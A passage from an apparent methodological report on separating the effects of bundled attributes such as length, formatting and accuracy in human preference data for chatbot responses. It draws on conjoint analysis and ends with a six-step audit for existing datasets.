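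*APM* (2026), a work on adapting chatbots' style to their users, groups attributes of chatbot responses that rise and fall together. One group has verbosity, walls of text and sophisticated vocabulary at one end, and simple language and terseness at the other. Each of these five attributes has a loading of at least 0.79 in absolute value, so it follows the group's common pattern closely. Preference labels on such responses could show whether raters prefer long answers with sophisticated vocabulary to short, plain ones, but would give little evidence of whether raters are reacting to the length or the vocabulary. Other attributes vary little. Scores for "articulate" average 8.24 with a standard deviation of 1.10, compared with a standard deviation of 3.34 for "prescriptive".

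These figures describe variation across all responses, but the developer needs variation within pairs. If answers to legal questions are always wordy and answers to small talk are always terse, verbosity varies widely across the dataset but never between two answers to the same prompt.

### Sampling decides which attributes vary

PRISM's responses were sampled independently from 21 models and differ mostly in style, while Community Alignment's came from one model asked for diverse values and differ mostly in content. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) explain why they built Community Alignment this way in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They checked whether four answers to an everyday prompt included at least one that reflected a given kind of values. With independent sampling, at least one answer leaned towards traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one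 emphasised economic and physical security 30% of the time. Asking for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Making the sampling more random had no consistent effect.

They also tested what a model can learn from each kind of data. They had a language model label responses to PRISM's prompts in favour of one chosen kind of values, so they knew what the labels rewarded. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled responses hardly moved towards those values, even when the responses came from all 21 models. Models fine-tuned on the diverse responses beat the original model in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons.

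Asking for diverse answers gives raters something to choose between, but it doesn't separate the attributes that come with each answer. In Community Alignment, for example, answers that emphasise sustainability are often also less relevant. A developer who wants to separate the two has to ask for both relevant and irrelevant answers, each with and without an emphasis on sustainability.

Developers could also pair two answers from the same model, so that differences in accuracy don't come bundled with differences between models' formatting habits. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* gives some reason to think that accuracy would still vary enough. In its sample of Arena votes, differences between models' averages account for only 9% of the variance in judged accuracy. Some of the other 91% comes from differences in prompt difficulty and from the AI judge's mistakes,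 so developers would still have to check how often two answers to the same prompt differ in accuracy.

### Varying several attributes at random

Market researchers have dealt with bundled attributes since the 1970s with conjoint analysis, in which people choose between invented products whose attributes the researcher varies. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, worked out what the method measures when the researcher draws the attributes at random. In one of their experiments, 311 people chose between pairs of hypothetical presidential candidates with eight attributes, including age, religion and profession. The attributes could be combined into 186,624 candidates, but respondents judged only 1,733 pairs.

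That is enough because the researchers don't estimate a separate effect for every combination. They estimate one average for each attribute, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For the length of a response it would be

AMCE of length = average of [P(chosen | long, all else) − P(chosen | short, all else)],

where the average covers the response's other attributes and all the attributes of its competitor. If the researcher draws length independently of everything else, the estimate is simply how often long responses win minus how often short ones do. Accuracy can't distort it, since long and short responses are accurate equally often.

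Suppose a researcher prepares four versions of an answer and draws both members of each pair at random from the four. They win at these rates:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 79% |
| Inaccurate | 35% | 21% |

Length helps an accurate answer, perhaps by adding useful detail, and hurts an inaccurate one by adding mistakes. Accurate versions win 72% of the time and inaccurate ones 28%, so the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of accuracy is 44 points. Long and short versions both win 50% of the time, so the AMCE of length is zero. In ordinary data, 80% of long answers might be accurate and only 20% of short ones. Against the same competitors, long answers would then win 67% of the time and short ones 41%, and length would seem to add 26 points.

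The main limitation of an AMCE is that it depends on how the other attributes were distributed. If 90% of the answers being studied are accurate and the competitors stay the same, length adds 0.9 × 14 − 0.1 × 14 ≈ 11 points instead of zero. Each figure is correct for its own mix of answers, but a developer whose model is right 90% of the time needs the 11-point figure. Hainmueller and colleagues found a similar dependence in an immigration experiment. Being a doctor instead of a janitor raised an applicant's chance of admission by 22 points among applicants with no plans to look for work, but by only 7 among those who already had a contract with an employer.

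They recommend giving all combinations equal weight unless there is a good reason not to, and warn that a researcher could choose weights that produce the desired result. The researcher can also reweight the results to match real responses, provided the experiment included the relevant combinations. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2023) defends the AMCE as a meaningful summary of individual preferences under any distribution, but a developer still can't apply an AMCE from one mix of responses to another. With only two attributes, it is safer to report all four win rates.

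Combinations of attributes that make no sense have to be excluded. Hainmueller and colleagues excluded profiles of research scientists without formal education, so their estimated effect of education covers only the professions open to people at both levels being compared. A chatbot experiment would have to exclude refusals that contain a complete worked solution, so its estimated effect of worked solutions would not apply to refusals. Combinations that are merely unusual should stay in, because they separate the attributes. Hainmueller and colleagues checked whether odd profiles made people answer differently by comparing respondents who had seen many of them with respondents who had seen few, and found similar effects in both groups.

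### Conjoint analysis with generated text

In a conjoint experiment, the researcher can set an attribute directly, for example by listing a candidate's age as 52 in a table that every respondent can read. With chatbot responses, the researcher can randomise only the instructions to a language model, and the model may change other attributes too, as in the rewriting experiments. Writing all versions from one list of facts should help limit these changes, but the researcher still has to measure the finished texts to see which attributes changed.

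Readers may also guess at attributes they can't observe. Hainmueller and colleagues warn that respondents who see too few attributes use them to infer the others, much as readers of a confident answer may assume it is accurate. Listing more attributes reduces the guessing but can overwhelm people. Consumer research cited by Hainmueller and colleagues suggests that decisions get worse with more than about ten attributes.

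*From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) presents an open-source platform that uses AI to generate the material for conjoint experiments. In a first study, 55 people made 440 choices between generated images of care robots, which varied in design style, size, means of locomotion and location. Size and locomotion influenced the choices most. Researchers could apply the design to chatbot answers, but readers may not notice a wrong date as readily as viewers notice a robot's size.

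### Who judges which responses

Randomising attributes doesn't help if the raters who see one kind of prompt differ from those who see another. Arena assigns models to users at random, but users write their own prompts and decide whether to vote. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* notes that people may be more likely to vote when a response suits their tastes, so its estimates rest on the assumption that the mix of tastes among voters is the same whichever responses are shown.

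The gold standard, according to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, is to assign prompts and responses at random across a representative population. Zhang and colleagues came close in a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, where each participant judged responses to 20 prompts drawn at random from 60. Participants didn't choose their prompts, so differences in judgments between prompts can't come from differences in who chose each one. But 60 prompts cover few of the things people ask a chatbot.

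In Community Alignment, annotators judged responses both to prompts they were given and to prompts they wrote themselves. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. An analyst can therefore see how raters differ on identical material, then check whether the same weights hold when people ask their own questions. But ten votes give only a rough estimate of a single choice rate. If seven of ten raters prefer one response to another, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 89%.

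*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes a design for long responses and conversations, which people find hard to compare side by side. Two models answer the prompt, the person rates one answer chosen at random, and the researcher records the features of both. Because the choice was random, the researcher can compare ratings among people whose prompts produced similar pairs of answers. This accounts for differences between raters and prompts, but the attributes remain bundled because the two answers still differ in many features.

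### Asking about single attributes

Researchers can ask people which attributes mattered to their choice instead of inferring it. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* with 36 people who compared pictures of mushrooms. The mushrooms had six features, such as colour and smell, and each participant received rules for how much every feature added to a mushroom's tastiness. One group only chose the better of two mushrooms. A second group also compared them feature by feature, and a third did all this and described in words which features had mattered.

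Reward models trained on the third group's answers became accurate after fewer comparisons, especially when few features mattered. Part of the gain comes from using the features people didn't mention. If someone mentions only colour, the method assumes that the other differences between the mushrooms were irrelevant to that choice, and creates additional training pairs by swapping them. The second group took longer than the first and found the task harder, but the third group, which had the most to do, did not. With 12 people per group, this pattern may be due to chance.

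The method is harder to apply to chatbot responses. A program can swap the colours of two mushrooms, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult to swap, say, the toxicity of two texts. Participants also followed rules they had been given, so the study doesn't show that people can report their own reasons just as well. A rater who has just chosen a response may describe it as more accurate to justify the choice.

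It would be better for one group of raters to choose between responses and a separate group, with sources at hand, to check their accuracy. Asking the first group about accuracy as well would show what they believed when they chose, and comparing their answers with the second group's would show how often raters reward responses that only seem accurate.

### Choosing pairs that break a correlation

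A developer can also generate more pairs than raters will judge and select the most informative ones. In the invented example with bullet points, the accurate response has the bullet points in 80% of pairs. Of 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, only 1,000 would have the bullet points in the less accurate response. If the developer generates 12,500 pairs and scores them on both attributes, it will find 2,500 of these pairs, and raters can judge them along with 2,500 of the other kind. The two attributes are then uncorrelated, and the weights are as precise as they would be with about 56% more randomly chosen pairs.

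Labelling only the conflicts would be a mistake, because every accurate response would then lack bullet points and the attributes would be perfectly correlated again, in the opposite direction. The scores also have to be reliable, since a pair may look like a conflict only because the fact-checker made a mistake. If conflicts are rare, such mistakes can make up a large share of the selected pairs. The developer should also keep a random sample of pairs, because win rates among selected pairs don't describe the original source.

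Several studies have chosen their material in this way. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether people prefer texts with words that training on human feedback may encourage. It generated variants of abstracts with 90 to 110 words, then selected 30 pairs that differed most in these words but matched in length. The word scores also counted some terms that probably don't affect anyone's preference, such as "radar", which makes a real preference harder to detect. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India chose between chatbots' advice on three diseases and explained their choices.

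Selecting examples carefully can also reduce the number of labels needed to learn one person's tastes. Movva and colleagues fitted personal weights for paragraphs versus lists, using only a few conversations per annotator. Predictions improved more when they chose the conversations with the largest differences in this feature than when they chose at random.

### An audit for an existing dataset

Most analysts work with pairs that someone else collected. The audit below starts with the steps that take less work. Its example is the 19-point advantage that Movva and colleagues found for Markdown formatting in Arena.

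1. State which quantity is wanted. This costs only some discussion and may make the other steps unnecessary. An analyst who wants to predict Arena votes can test the regression on new votes. One who wants to know how a trained model will behave needs that model's responses and the checks after training described in the previous section. The remaining steps are for estimating how much raters value formatting. The analyst also has to decide which attributes are part of that value, such as being easy to skim, and which merely accompany it, such as accuracy. No later step will reveal a mistake in that decision.

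2. Tabulate overlap. For every two attributes, count how often one response has more of both and how often each response has more of one. For 32 features that makes 496 small tables, which take a computer little time once the scores exist. Scoring is the expensive part. For *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, one language model scored the accuracy of 256,634 responses and a second rescored a sample. The two agreed on whether accuracy was low, medium or high for an estimated 81% of responses. Random errors in the scores make attributes look easier to separate than they are. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.9 appears as 0.45. The tables also miss cases in which several attributes together predict another, so the analyst should regress each feature on all the rest.

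3. Fit the weights jointly and then separately by type of prompt. This takes little computing time but uses up data, since dividing the pairs among five equally common types makes the standard errors about 2.2 times as large. The differences can matter. In Arena, a fully accurate answer beats one that scores 7 out of 10 in 57% of comparisons on an average prompt. On prompts one standard deviation closer to those where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win, the figure is 54%. Separate fits still miss differences within a type of prompt, and they can't tell whether the prompts or the people who wrote them are responsible.

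4. Vary the controls. Estimate the effect of formatting with and without length, accuracy, refusals and the identity of the model, and report the results as differences in win rate so that they are comparable. If 19 points become 8 when accuracy enters the regression, the original figure mostly reflected better answers. The regressions are cheap, but an analyst who runs dozens can pick a flattering one, so the list should be fixed beforehand and all the results published. Stable results are only mildly reassuring, because every regression may lack the same attribute.

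5. Bound the effect of an omitted attribute. The direction comes first. People like clear explanations, which probably go with good formatting, so leaving out clarity would make 19 points too high. The sensitivity analysis described earlier then shows how strong clarity would have to be to account for the result. This step needs no new data, but it relies on the analyst's judgement of what is plausible, and an analyst who thinks only of clarity will miss an attribute that biases the estimate the other way.

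6. Test the largest weights experimentally, using versions of a response that differ in one attribute. The full 19 points correspond to a win rate of about 59.5%, and half of them to about 55%. Telling these apart requires a margin of error of about 2.5 points, or some 1,500 independent judgements. At three minutes each and Community Alignment's pay of $28 to $90 an hour, that comes to between $2,100 and $6,750 for one attribute, plus the cost of writing and checking the versions. The result applies only to changes of the size tested and to the prompts and raters in the experiment. It is worth including one or two attributes with weights near zero, because an omitted attribute can also cancel out a real preference.
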